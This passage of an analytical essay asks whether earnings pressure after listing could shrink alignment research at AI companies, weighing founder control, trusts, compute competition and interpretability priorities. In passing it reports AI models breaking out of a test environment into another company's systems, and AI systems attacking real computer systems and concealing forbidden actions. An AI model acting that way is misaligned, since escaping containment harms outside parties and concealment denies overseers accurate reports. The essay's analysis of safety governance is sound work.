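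OpenAI introduced this cost voluntarily and told customers it would not charge them for it. It also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Both steps followed an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. So a company can accept a large safety cost when a failure has just been in the news. It is harder to know what happens to such spending after two years without another incident, when the 20% still appears in every quarter's costs.

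Anthropic's new shareholders are another reason for concern, because inventors became more likely to leave the companies in Bernstein's study after those companies listed. Some of Anthropic's new owners will also be institutions that trade often, and managers may be more willing to cut research if such institutions own a large part of the company.

Good intentions may offer less protection than they seem to. Companies with better environmental ratings increased their pollution more when they narrowly met an earnings forecast. If that pattern isn't a measurement artefact, an AI company with a strong reputation for safety would have more room to cut safety spending for a quarter before anyone became suspicious.

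### Reliable models sell

Some alignment work pays for itself quickly. Businesses will not trust a model with their customers' data or their code if it ignores instructions, and Anthropic's alignment team trains the same model that the company sells. A manager who cut this work to improve one quarter's earnings might lose customers in the next. Evidence from other industries suggests that managers are most tempted to cut spending that pays off late, so they probably would not cut this work.

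Research on systems that do not exist yet has no such protection. If earnings pressure did reach alignment teams, they would most likely shift effort from problems several years away to today's products, and the total budget might not fall at all. Bernstein similarly found that companies produced as many patents after going public as before, but less important ones. A published figure for total alignment spending would therefore miss part of the effect.

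Commercial value also makes it easier to change what counts as alignment research. Managers under pressure to show that they support safety can count more product work as alignment. OpenAI's dispute over which teams its 20% commitment covered shows how much room there is for this.

### Founders, trustees and public-benefit duties

Anthropic's founders are at much less risk of losing their jobs over disappointing results than executives at most listed companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders jointly own holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Shareholders who are angry about a missed forecast can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

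The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who spent more on alignment than shareholders wanted would therefore have a stronger legal defense than those of an ordinary company.

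But the duty is to balance these interests, and a board could decide that a smaller alignment budget this year strikes that balance. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the trust as a safeguard because the founders and employees together can overrule it. He considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

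OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. Its directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring. A committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI reviews its safety practices and, in the group's view, can in effect stop the release of a model. Releasing a dangerous model is plainly a decision about safety, but giving a research team fewer chips next quarter may look like ordinary budgeting, and the committee might never hear of it.

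The founders' voting control also doesn't remove their interest in the share price. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of commitments, about six times the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September. The spending is spread over many years and revenue should cover much of it, but the company may well need to raise more money, which is cheaper when its share price is high. Staff who hold shares also benefit from a high price, although the research cuts that Edmans and colleagues found in vesting quarters were small.

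Bernstein found that patent quality fell less where one person was both chief executive and chair, which gives some support to the idea that secure executives protect research. Anthropic would fall into Bernstein's other group, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. But both are founders and share control of the votes, which makes them more like the executives who held both posts. Alphabet's and Meta's executives have to be judged separately, because founders' control of one company is not evidence about dismissals at another.

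### A shorter horizon for other reasons

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Two weeks after Anthropic listed its shares, its interpretability team announced that it would give more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to fully understand how models work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

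On its face, this is what the short-termism literature would predict for a newly listed company. But Lindsey describes a change that took place over the past year, so it began well before the first day of trading. The reasons he gives are technical:

- More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Researchers need tools that look inside the model instead.
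- AI systems, Claude among them, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to find out why, and that often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

A complete explanation of a model's workings has also proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text have made progress.

The change would not have helped Anthropic reach an earnings target either. Moving a researcher from one question to another doesn't change their salary, so profit stays the same. And 18 months is six quarters away, too late to help a manager meet the current quarter's target.

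A team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave up the ambition to reverse-engineer models and chose to work directly on problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well, testing progress by experiment. Google has been a listed company since 2004, so a new listing can't explain the timing. Two teams with very different owners reached much the same conclusion, and the simplest explanation is that they faced the same scientific difficulties.

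Expectations of rapid AI progress may also shorten research horizons. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If models are changing that fast, a ten-year project may finish too late to be useful. Choosing an 18-month project for that reason gives up no long-run value, so it isn't short-termism.

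Commercial pressure may still have played a part. Researchers may choose projects that look useful because they know their managers prefer them, even if no one mentions the share price. The change would be more worrying if Anthropic had also cut the team's staff or computing, or if other alignment teams had abandoned long-range work soon after the listing without a scientific reason.

### Telling the causes apart

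If an alignment team does lose resources, the timing and form of the cut would help to show why.

| | Pressure to meet a profit target | Competition for computing |
|---|---|---|
| When the cut comes | When profit is about to fall slightly short of the target | When customers or new models need more chips |
| What managers cut | Hiring, and computing they can stop renting | Computing, even if the company has already paid for it |
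| When the budget recovers | After the company has reported its results | After new data centres open |

OpenAI's refusals fit the right-hand column better, because they continued for months, concerned chips rather than salaries, and began when the company had no published profit to protect. But when investors judge a company by its growth, customers' demand for chips is part of the financial pressure, so a cut could belong in both columns. If other companies also set computing budgets every quarter, the timing of a cut would not help much to tell the columns apart either, because cuts made for any reason would tend to coincide with the reporting cycle.

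Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Terry found a gap in research growth using 10,664 annual results, and even that estimate was imprecise. Four AI companies together produce only 16 quarterly results a year, not all of which will fall close to a target, and a single large incident or new data centre could outweigh any effect of earnings pressure. An assessor with internal records of each quarter's alignment staff and computing, and of the requests managers refused and why, could learn more from one company than outsiders could from the published accounts of all four.
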